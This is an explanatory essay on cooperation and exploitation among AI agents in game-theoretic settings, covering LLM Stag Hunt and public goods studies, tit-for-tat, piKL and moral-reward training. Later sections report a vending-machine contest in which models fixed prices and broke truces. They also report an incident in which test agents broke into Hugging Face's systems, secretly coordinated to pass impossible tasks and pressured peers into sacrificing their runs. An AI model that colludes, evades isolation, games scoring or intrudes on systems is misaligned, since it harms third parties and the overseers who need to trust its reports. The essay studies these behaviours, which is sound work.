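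An agent is willing to be exploited if it accepts that a co-player may gain at its expense. A cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes this risk. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, nobody can exploit a stag hunter, because a hare hunter earns 3 whether the other player hunts stag or hare.

To test an agent's tolerance of variance directly, an experimenter could tell it that a random draw decides the co-player's move, and vary the stated probability of stag around 3/4. An agent that maximises its average payoff would switch from hare to stag at 3/4. In the experiments below, the agents form their own expectations about the other players, so a cautious choice could reflect low expectations as much as a dislike of variance.

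### A one-word message

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested language models in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player earned 10 points if all four hunted stag. If anyone hunted hare, each hare hunter earned 3 points and each stag hunter earned nothing. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average than hunting hare if the chance that all three others join is above 30 per cent. If the three decide independently and are equally likely to join, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to join to reach that threshold. If each is 50 per cent likely to join, hunting stag earns an average of 1.25 points, compared with 3 for hunting hare.

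The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all of them open models from 2024, and the prompt included an instruction to maximise their own score. In some games, each could send the group a single word before choosing. The reported cooperation rates were:

| Group | No messages | One-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 48.3% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 50.0% or 100% |

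The last cell has two values because the study's main table gives 50 per cent and its detailed analysis gives 100. The payoffs support the higher figure, because every player earned exactly 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone hunted stag in every round. The main table therefore seems to halve the rate. If it does the same for the mixed groups, their true rate with messages was about 97 per cent.

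The groups quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Players have no reason to lie about their move in this game, because a hare hunter gains nothing if the others hunt stag. Announcements were much less reliable in the social dilemmas that Shi and colleagues studied, because a player there could profit from misleading the others.

The result mainly measures what the models expected of each other. A model that maximises its average payoff should hunt hare if it expects the others to, so the 0 per cent rate without messages doesn't show an aversion to variance. The message prompt also suggested that the word was for coordinating with the others, which may itself have encouraged cooperation.

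Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send messages in a ten-round public goods game, where players can exploit cooperators. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. After contributing, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the tokens but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. The players would have earned 200 each by contributing nothing and never punishing. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

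When each contributed token returned a full token to every player, including the contributor, contributions rose from 55 per cent without messages to 100 per cent with them. Players no longer lost anything by contributing, so they again needed messages only to coordinate.

### Lessons from earlier games

The same study tested whether a curriculum of simpler games would prepare models for the public goods game with punishment. The models played a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with two players, then one with four, and then a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson from the record, and the researchers added it to the models' next prompts. Unlike the training described in earlier sections, this did not change the models' parameters.

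| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game | Compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Full curriculum in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full curriculum in order | 153.6 | −27.4% |

The lessons explain much of this loss. Defecting is often the best choice in a three-round game, and one lesson recommended defecting from the first round. Models applied this advice to a longer game in which cooperation could have raised their payoffs. With the full curriculum, 62 per cent of the written explanations analysed showed this pessimism about cooperation. When the researchers replaced the lessons with general advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the share fell below 5 per cent and the average payoff rose to 251.1.

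That payoff is also 19 per cent higher than with no preparation, although the models apparently carried only bland advice from one game to the next. This suggests that small changes in a prompt can have large effects in this game. Because Madmoun and Lahlou did not test the curriculum in the Stag Hunt, the study doesn't show whether messages work better than lessons at persuading agents to risk hunting stag. It measures how models respond to possible exploitation after advice that mostly warned them about it.

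### The collective-risk dilemma

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game that economists have used to model climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

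When p is 0.1, players in a group that contributes nothing keep an average of 36 units each, compared with 20 if the group meets the target. When p is 0.9, contributing nothing leaves them an average of only 4. The group therefore does better by meeting the target when p is above 1/2, but each player still depends on the others to contribute. If the other five either all contribute their shares or all contribute nothing, a player does better on average by contributing 20 when the chance that they contribute is above 1/9 at p = 0.9, or above 2/3 at p = 0.6.

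Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in groups of identical copies. The table shows the average total contribution per player. For the last three columns, they removed moral language from the prompt and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk | 10% or 90% risk | No risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
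|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, the first four models contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people adjusted much more. They reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

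Aversion to variance could explain why a model contributes 20 units at 10 per cent risk, giving up 16 units on average to avoid a small chance of losing everything. But it cannot explain why four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, where there was no loss to prevent. This suggests that they were following a habit of contributing an equal share. Stating the goal largely removed this habit in Claude and Gemini, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk once the goal was stated.

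When the researchers asked in separate prompts which choice had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed the same. A player who strongly dislikes variance could deliberately contribute the same amount despite the change in risk, so these answers alone don't prove that the models failed to use the payoff comparison when choosing their contributions.

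Huynh and colleagues tested how each model responds when others fail to contribute by placing it with five programs that never contributed. The target was therefore out of reach from the start, although the model could not know this immediately. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed between 8 and 14 units while success still seemed possible and almost nothing afterwards. Qwen contributed another 12 units after the target had become impossible, and Grok another 11. No belief about the other players could justify those later contributions, but the researchers did not display the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of them.

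Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in only 2 per cent of games because they contributed 2 units each for nine rounds and then mostly stopped in the last. A single Qwen agent could also make a group fail when the other members contributed exactly their share. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it.

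Mixed groups also reveal exploitation, because whoever contributes less earns more than the others. Grok earned less than its partners in every pairing. In a group with five copies of Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units and relied on them to fill the pool. Grok's lower earnings don't show that it willingly accepted exploitation, though, since it contributed about as much when there was no risk and every player was a copy of Grok.

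Huynh and colleagues then simulated populations in which agents copy models that earn more. In a population of six agents, Qwen did best because it contributed less than its partners. At 90 per cent risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents met many different groups, Gemini did best at 50 and 90 per cent risk. It contributed exactly its share and reached the target whenever it played with copies of itself. These gains made up for its losses to players that contributed less.

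## When agents give up a winning move

An agent can finish behind some of its co-players and still score well overall, as Gemini did in the large population. Whether it was right to pass up an advantage depends on what was gained in return and who gained it.

### Three kinds of sacrifice

A sacrifice here means a move that pays the agent less now than another move it could have made. It may be one of three things:

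- **An investment** pays the agent back later in the same game. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate is investing. So is an agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat player after a run of mutual defection. This costs 1 point in the current round, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it leads to a total worth 27, compared with 10 from continued defection.
- **A team sacrifice** benefits a group whose members share a reward. Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs make this kind of sacrifice when they cooperate with a defector.
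- **An unrewarded sacrifice** brings the agent nothing, and its training never rewarded anything like it.

An agent that maximises only its own payoff gives up a winning move only as an investment. Agents make sacrifices for their team when the developer has chosen to make them share rewards. OpenAI did this when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average result rather than its own, from 0 (only its own) to 1 (only the average). At 1, an agent benefits from a sacrifice whenever its four teammates together gain more than it loses. At 0.5, they have to gain more than six times what it loses.

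An agent that learned to sacrifice for its team may keep doing so after training, when it no longer shares a reward with anyone. The sacrifice then only hurts the agent, so an observer who sees just the final behavior can't tell why the agent learned it.

### Winning a match and scoring well

Tit-for-tat illustrates the difference between winning and scoring well, because it can never finish a match ahead of its co-player. When both players make the same move, they earn the same. When only one defects, that player gains 5 points on the other. The final margin is therefore

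tit-for-tat's score − co-player's score = 5 × (tit-for-tat's defections − co-player's defections).

Tit-for-tat only copies the co-player's earlier defections, so in a match of n rounds it defects exactly as often as the co-player did in the first n − 1. Their scores can differ only because of the co-player's move in the last round. If the co-player cooperates then, the match is a draw, and if the co-player defects, tit-for-tat loses by 5 points. This holds for any co-player and any number of rounds, as long as tit-for-tat makes no mistakes.

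Tournaments usually rank players by total points, not wins. Suppose four tit-for-tat players and one unconditional defector each play one ten-round match against every other player. The defector wins all four of its matches by 14 points to 9, for a total of 56. Each tit-for-tat player wins none, but earns 30 points in each of three matches and 9 in the fourth, for a total of 99. The defector finishes last on points, though it would come first if the organisers ranked players by wins.

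If the field instead has one tit-for-tat player, one unconditional cooperator and three defectors, each defector earns 84 points, tit-for-tat 57 and the cooperator 30. To outscore defectors, tit-for-tat needs enough co-players that will cooperate with it.

### Partners and rivals

Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak generalised this contrast in 2018 by distinguishing partners from rivals. A partner cooperates fully with any co-player that does the same, and prevents any co-player from averaging more than the reward for mutual cooperation. A co-player may still earn more than the partner does. A rival never lets the co-player earn more than it does, even if both earn little as a result. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner if it forgives no more than a third of defections. Unconditional defectors and extortioners are rivals.

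In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) write that rivals do well in head-to-head matches and partners do well in large populations. Against generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of 1/3, an unconditional defector averages 2.33 points a round and its co-player averages 0.67, so the defector is ahead in a population of two. In a larger population, the partners also play each other and earn 3 points a round in those matches, which raises their average. The table shows the average for each type when one defector joins a population of partners and everyone plays everyone else.

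| Population | The defector | Each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 2.33 | 2.88 |

With five or more players, the partners earn more in total than the defector, although each of them loses its individual match against it. If players copy whoever earns the most, defection spreads in the smaller populations and dies out in the larger ones.

A strategy can also be both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat almost qualifies, since it cooperates with cooperators and never falls more than 5 points behind, but one mistake is enough to end cooperation between two copies. Murase and Baek searched exhaustively for strategies that fill both roles. They highlight one called CAPRI, named after its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. After defecting by mistake, CAPRI accepts punishment without retaliating, which lets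 cooperation resume. It did well in simulated evolution under a broad range of conditions, so an agent does not always have to give up cooperation to protect itself.

### What an instruction to win does

An agent that follows an instruction to beat its co-player should try to maximize the difference between its own payoff and the co-player's, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. The table shows the row player's payoff minus the column player's.

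| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | −5 |
| **Defect** | +5 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation is now worth no more than mutual defection, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter defection. An agent that defects against the grim strategy gains 5 once and loses nothing afterwards, however much it values the future. Repetition therefore can't sustain cooperation between players who only want to win, although it can between players who want a high score.

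Cooperation is also harder to sustain when an agent partly wants to beat its co-player. If an agent values its own payoff minus w times the co-player's, cooperating with grim is worthwhile only when the discount factor is at least (2 + 3w)/(4 + w). This threshold rises from 0.5 when w is 0 to 0.78 when w is 0.5 and 1 when w is 1.

With three or more players, two can get ahead of the rest by working together, as allies in Diplomacy do, but an agreement among all the players can't put everyone ahead.

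### The vending-machine contest

In July 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published the results of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each model ran a simulated vending machine in the same location and could email the others, trade with them and send them money. According to TechFeed, the models knew their competitors were AIs but not which ones.

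They repeatedly agreed on prices and then broke the agreements. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Andon Labs' count in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 wrote at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products.

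Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's description of one such agreement. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Undercutting in this way has the structure of a defection. Suppose all customers buy from the cheapest of the three machines and split evenly when prices are equal. For every 300 bottles sold, a seller that keeps the agreement sells 100 and earns $65, while one that undercuts by a cent sells all 300 and earns $192. If the others respond by cutting prices until nobody makes a profit, keeping the agreement is better when the discount factor is above about 0.66. The simulation covers a year of trading, so a patient seller could have had good reason to keep its word. But real customers may not switch machines over one cent, and limited stock would reduce the gain from undercutting.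 If all three machines would have sold out at $2.15 anyway, as Sol had promised the others, the seller that undercut would only have sold out sooner.

The contest is weaker evidence about the effect of telling agents to win, because there seems to be no published evidence that the July prompt told the models to beat each other. An earlier Andon Labs post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), gives the goal as maximising the agent's money balance over time. The broken truces therefore show models taking a short-term gain in a competitive setting, perhaps because they treated it as a contest. Andon Labs could test this by running the same market with two prompts, one that mentions a ranking and one that mentions only the balance.

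The count of broken truces also depends on how many truces each model made. A model that refuses every agreement has none to break, so a rate per agreement would be more informative. Breaking the most truces also didn't clearly earn a model more money. In the round that TechFeed describes, Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

Keeping these agreements would also have hurt customers, who pay more under a price floor. The May post describes how Opus 4.8 passed up some gains of this kind. It still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive behavior it had seen in several of them. Opus 4.8 also performed worse. Giving up profitable but dishonest moves may have cost it money, but a comparison between different models can't separate that effect from differences in ability.

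### Passing over the best move in Diplomacy

Developers have built some programs to pass over the move they rate highest. The best-known examples come from research on Diplomacy in 2021 and 2022. DORA, which learned without human games, played poorly with agents other than itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* used a different approach, piKL, which plans ahead but stays close to the way people play.

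piKL starts with a network trained to imitate human games, which gives each move a a probability h(a). A search then estimates the move's value, Q(a). The program chooses a policy π, giving each move a probability π(a), that maximises

average value of its moves − λ × distance from human play.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/h(a)) over the moves the policy makes. It is zero when the policy matches human play and grows as the policy favours moves that people rarely choose. For fixed values, the best policy is

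π(a) = h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is close to 0, the program nearly always picks the highest-valued move. When λ is very large, it copies people.

In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a co-player that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points and defecting earns 3. If people cooperate 80 per cent of the time in this situation, the program almost never cooperates when λ is 0.1, but it cooperates 17 per cent of the time when λ is 0.5, 47 per cent when λ is 1 and 75 per cent when λ is 5. Each time it cooperates, it gives up 1.5 points by its own estimate.

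In Diplomacy, a program could stay close to human play without playing much worse. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that a small penalty for departing from human play (λ = 0.001) raised the score by about 5 per cent over ordinary search and predicted human moves about 6 per cent more accurately. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitation network and scored much higher.

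The value of a move in Diplomacy depends on what the other players will do, and ordinary search can arrive at forecasts that don't match how people play. A move with a high estimated value may fail because it relies on support that no human ally would give. Earlier programs had used similar penalties, but *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that they were usually meant to speed up learning and exploration, not to coordinate with people. Meta's Cicero, which played the version of Diplomacy with written messages against people in 2022, also used piKL for planning.

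A program of this kind passes up a seemingly winning move because it gives less weight to its own estimates when they favor moves that people rarely make, not out of generosity. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the estimates are exact, the same rule actually lowers the agent's score.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that some agents had risked or ended their own tasks to get information for others.

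Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to pass anyway. An agent that ran some of these experiments could ruin its own task, and only the other agents could use the result.

The investigators give no total for these experiments. They describe an early wave of volunteers, most of them near the end of their budgets, and a handful of individual agents:

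| Agent | What prompted it | Its own prospects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49903 | Its own idea | Thought it could still pass | Withdrew minutes before submitting |
| 53927 | Another agent's request | Little budget left | Stopped running and never reported back |
| Unnamed | Permission from another agent, if it accepted "permadeath" | Expected to fail | Decided to go ahead |
| KAM1196A | An earlier promise, then pressure | Expected to fail, but had budget left | Apparently agreed, not confirmed |
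| URI23816B | Recruitment by another agent | Probably near the end of its budget | Sent back useful information |
| EARLY[big] | Recruitment by another agent | Expected to fail, but had a very large budget left | Agreed, result unknown |

The agents that expected to fail had seen an answer they were not supposed to have, and thought the scoring system would disqualify them for it. OpenAI had not included such a check, so some of these agents may have given up a task they could have passed, while believing they had almost nothing to lose.

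The agents' general behavior also differed from that of the naive learners in earlier sections. They freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any of them free-riding on the others' work. They rarely traded favors explicitly.

### How strong the evidence is

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. Wijk and colleagues warn that these analysis agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, running about 5 per cent of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled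 them.

The quoted reasoning is good evidence that some agents wrote about helping others at their own expense. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, and then that fairness and the value to many others favored going ahead. But these passages don't show how common the behavior was, because the analysis agents had searched for examples of helping. A written reason also may not be the cause of a decision, as the study of hidden words about exploitation in DeepSeek's activations suggests.

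The closest available figure for how often agents give up a winning move concerns a different decision, joining the attack on Hugging Face. Analysis agents classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. They tagged 21 as wanting to help peers or return favours, and 97 as wanting access to the scoring system or information about it. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail.

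### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their own tasks. A reader suggested this in response to an essay by one of the investigators, first published on Planned Obsolescence, arguing that communicating and influencing the evaluator can help an agent finish a task. This explains most of the cooperation well, since an agent could share a discovery as an investment, expecting to benefit from what others do with it.

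An agent's interest in its own score doesn't explain why it would try an experiment that ends its run, because it can't use the result. An agent that expects to fail loses little by trying the experiment, but that isn't a reason to try it. If the agent cares only about its own score and has no chance of passing, it should be indifferent. Something else must lead it to try the experiment, though that influence can be very weak. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has also said in an interview that some agents helped the others after solving their own tasks legitimately.

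Training on shared rewards could supply the missing reason to give up a winning move. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of tasks the group solves, and one of them has a 20 per cent chance of solving its own task. If giving up its attempt raises each of the other four agents' chances by more than 5 percentage points, the expected reward rises and training reinforces the sacrifice. The agent could then keep making the sacrifice in a test where no other agent shares its reward.

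There is some evidence for such training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes some unrequested collaboration during earlier training to carry-over from multi-agent training. Neither statement shows that the agents shared a reward, or that giving up its own result ever increased an agent's reward in training. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

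Persuasion is a better explanation for the later cases than for the early ones. Some agents recruited others, looking for those with little budget left and pressing them to take part. One argument was that an agent already facing disqualification had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others. In five of the six individual cases, another agent had asked for the sacrifice, given permission or applied pressure. But many of the early volunteers seem to have acted after only reading about the idea.

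Training could also have made the agents easy to persuade. If a developer rewards subordinate agents for their coordinator's result, the agents can learn to carry out assignments without working out who benefits. They would then follow a recruiter's request for the same reason, even if they had never had a score of their own to give up.

Imitation of human texts is the hardest explanation to test with the existing records. Language models are trained on many stories of people who sacrifice themselves for a group, and some agents used words such as "altruistic", "sacrifice" and "honor". Those words could have guided the agents' choices or merely described choices that had other causes. If models from other companies were trained on similar texts but don't behave this way in similar conditions, imitation alone can't explain the behavior.

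The cases suggest that a weak tendency to help or comply was enough to make the agents give up their remaining chances, because they saw little value in them. The clearest example of an agent with something to lose is consistent with this. Agent 49903 withdrew after estimating that its experiment had less than a 5 per cent chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its task. No case clearly shows an agent giving up what it believed was a good chance of success. Shared-reward training is a plausible source of the tendency, but the evidence is circumstantial.

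### Experiments that would separate them

An experimenter could test these explanations with a harmless version of the situation, varying one condition at a time. Each agent would work on an ordinary puzzle and could quit in order to send the others a useful clue. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Main cause | Nobody asks for the sacrifice | The agent has a good chance of solving its own puzzle | Same model before multi-agent training |
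|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to its own task | No sacrifice that ends the attempt | No sacrifice | No difference |
| Shared-reward training | Sacrifices continue | Sacrifices continue if the others gain more | Few sacrifices |
| Persuasion | Sacrifices mostly stop | Sacrifices depend on the pressure | Depends on how readily it follows requests |
| Imitation of human texts | Sacrifices continue if the situation resembles a familiar story | Sacrifices may continue | Sacrifices already occur |

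Another test would be to vary how many agents benefit from the sacrifice. An agent that learned from a shared reward should sacrifice more readily for a hundred others than for one, while an agent that only follows requests should be equally willing in both cases. The experimenter would also need to state clearly how each puzzle is scored, because an agent that wrongly fears disqualification might think it has nothing to lose by sacrificing.

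Only OpenAI could compare the model before and after multi-agent training, because that requires earlier versions of the model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to its own researchers. The other tests could still use GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but only a small share of the agents ran on it.

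## Changing the rewards or the rules

Opponent shaping produces cooperation by changing how an agent learns. A developer can also keep an ordinary training method and change what it rewards. Or whoever runs the platform where agents meet can change the rules of the game so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating.

### Moral rewards for a language model

Moral prompting is a weak remedy for defection. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act on it when doing so lowered their payoffs.

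Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, built the values into the reward instead. They trained Gemma 2 2B, the small model later used in the ShapeLLM experiments, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They compared four rewards:

- **Selfish:** the agent's own payoff.
- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against a co-player that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
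- **Combined:** the agent's own payoff, minus the same penalty.

With these payoffs, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, which makes the rewards easy to compare. The table shows the agent's reward for cooperating in the current round minus its reward for defecting.

| Reward | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
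| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Combined | +2 | −1 |

The combined reward favours cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, as tit-for-tat does. The agent doesn't have to learn that defection provokes retaliation, because the penalty is immediate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains up to 2 points, so a penalty of 3 would still outweigh that gain.

Tennant and colleagues trained their agents against tit-for-tat and against another learning model. The utilitarian agent learned to cooperate whatever the co-player did, while the deontological agent mostly defected after the co-player defected. The deontological rule permits this but doesn't reward it. Agents can't break the rule during a run of mutual defection, so two of them could defect against each other indefinitely without penalty.

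A moral reward can also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Tennant and colleagues showed this by first training a model on its own payoff and then switching to a moral reward. Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other simple games, including the Stag Hunt and Chicken. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model had learned a general principle. A model that had only learned to pick the cooperative move could do well in several of these games.

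Another approach trains agents on examples of good moves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral one, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. The moral player, which economists call *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight above 1/2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

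### Envy and guilt

Researchers had tried changing the rewards of simpler agents years earlier. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioral economics that penalises unequal payoffs. In a two-player game, the agent's reward is

own payoff − α × (how far it is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead).

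The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. An agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 5 points ahead, so its reward is 5 − 5β. When β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation, and the Prisoner's Dilemma turns into a Stag Hunt. Cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator, but defecting remains the best reply to a defector.

Hughes and colleagues used two video-game-like worlds with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them unpicked. Agents could fine one another in both games. The penalties for unequal rewards were calculated from a running average of recent rewards, since agents rarely collect apples at the same moment.

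Agents without these penalties failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Guilt worked well in Cleanup when enough agents had it, but helped only slightly in Harvest even when all five did. Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup, but in Harvest even one envious agent improved the result, because it fined agents that took too much. The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. At that α, with four co-players, an envious agent loses 1.25 points for each point by which another agent is ahead, so it can gain by fining that agent even if the fine brings it no apples.

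Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to timing. Depleting an orchard hurts everyone much later, and a learner struggles to connect that loss with its earlier actions. In contrast, the agent incurs guilt and fines while it is still taking the apples. The deontological penalty is also immediate, and it needs less information, because an agent can check whether its co-player just cooperated without knowing what the co-player earned.

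### Exploitation and unwilling developers

An agent trained to benefit others can be exploited, as the agents trained on summed rewards were in Trust-and-Split. The utilitarian agent is also vulnerable, but an agent that follows the pattern of the combined reward would lose only the first round to an unconditional defector, as tit-for-tat does. A moral reward therefore need not leave an agent defenceless if it makes cooperation conditional, though the agent would still handle mistakes poorly, like tit-for-tat.

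Conditional cooperation doesn't answer the other half of the objection, which is that developers have to choose to build agents that cooperate. A developer can change its own agent's reward but not a competitor's. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that we cannot assume every agent in an open system has received the same moral instructions, or that an instruction to sacrifice payoff will survive further training for payoff.

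### Four changes to the rules

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares changes to the game that are meant to work among selfish agents. Its six players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The prompts hid the games' names and told each model to maximise its own total points. The benchmark includes four social dilemmas:

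- **The Prisoner's Dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **A public goods game** with three players. Each keeps or contributes one unit, and the contributions grow by half before all three share them equally.
- **The Traveler's Dilemma**, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so they can end up earning 2 each instead of 5.
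- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns. They choose simultaneously, and earn 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.

In single games with unchanged rules, the recent models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time, but it contributed in only about a fifth of public goods games. The Gemini version without reasoning and Qwen also defected, so reasoning while answering can't fully explain the defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even these models on text produced by reasoning models.

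The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new co-players each round and see their recent records. A basic version shows only the co-player's own games. An extended version also shows the records of its earlier partners, and of their partners.
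- **Mediation:** a player may hand its move to a mediator, which follows a published rule that depends on how many players have done so.
- **Contracts:** players can sign an agreement that attaches payments to moves. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the models voted, and they then played under the winning design. The researchers ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, which avoids the noise of random game lengths. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

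The table shows how much of the gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
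| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Basic reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% | not tested |
| Extended reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% | not tested |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% | 100.0% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Game theory alone would not have predicted such large differences. Tewolde and colleagues proved that selfish players can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and under repetition or extended reputation if the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, so we can't tell from the proof which outcome the players will reach.

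### A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 agree that if only one of them defects, it pays the other an amount x. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − x and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better when x is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns x and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when x is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better reply to either move. With a payment of 3, the game becomes:

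| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

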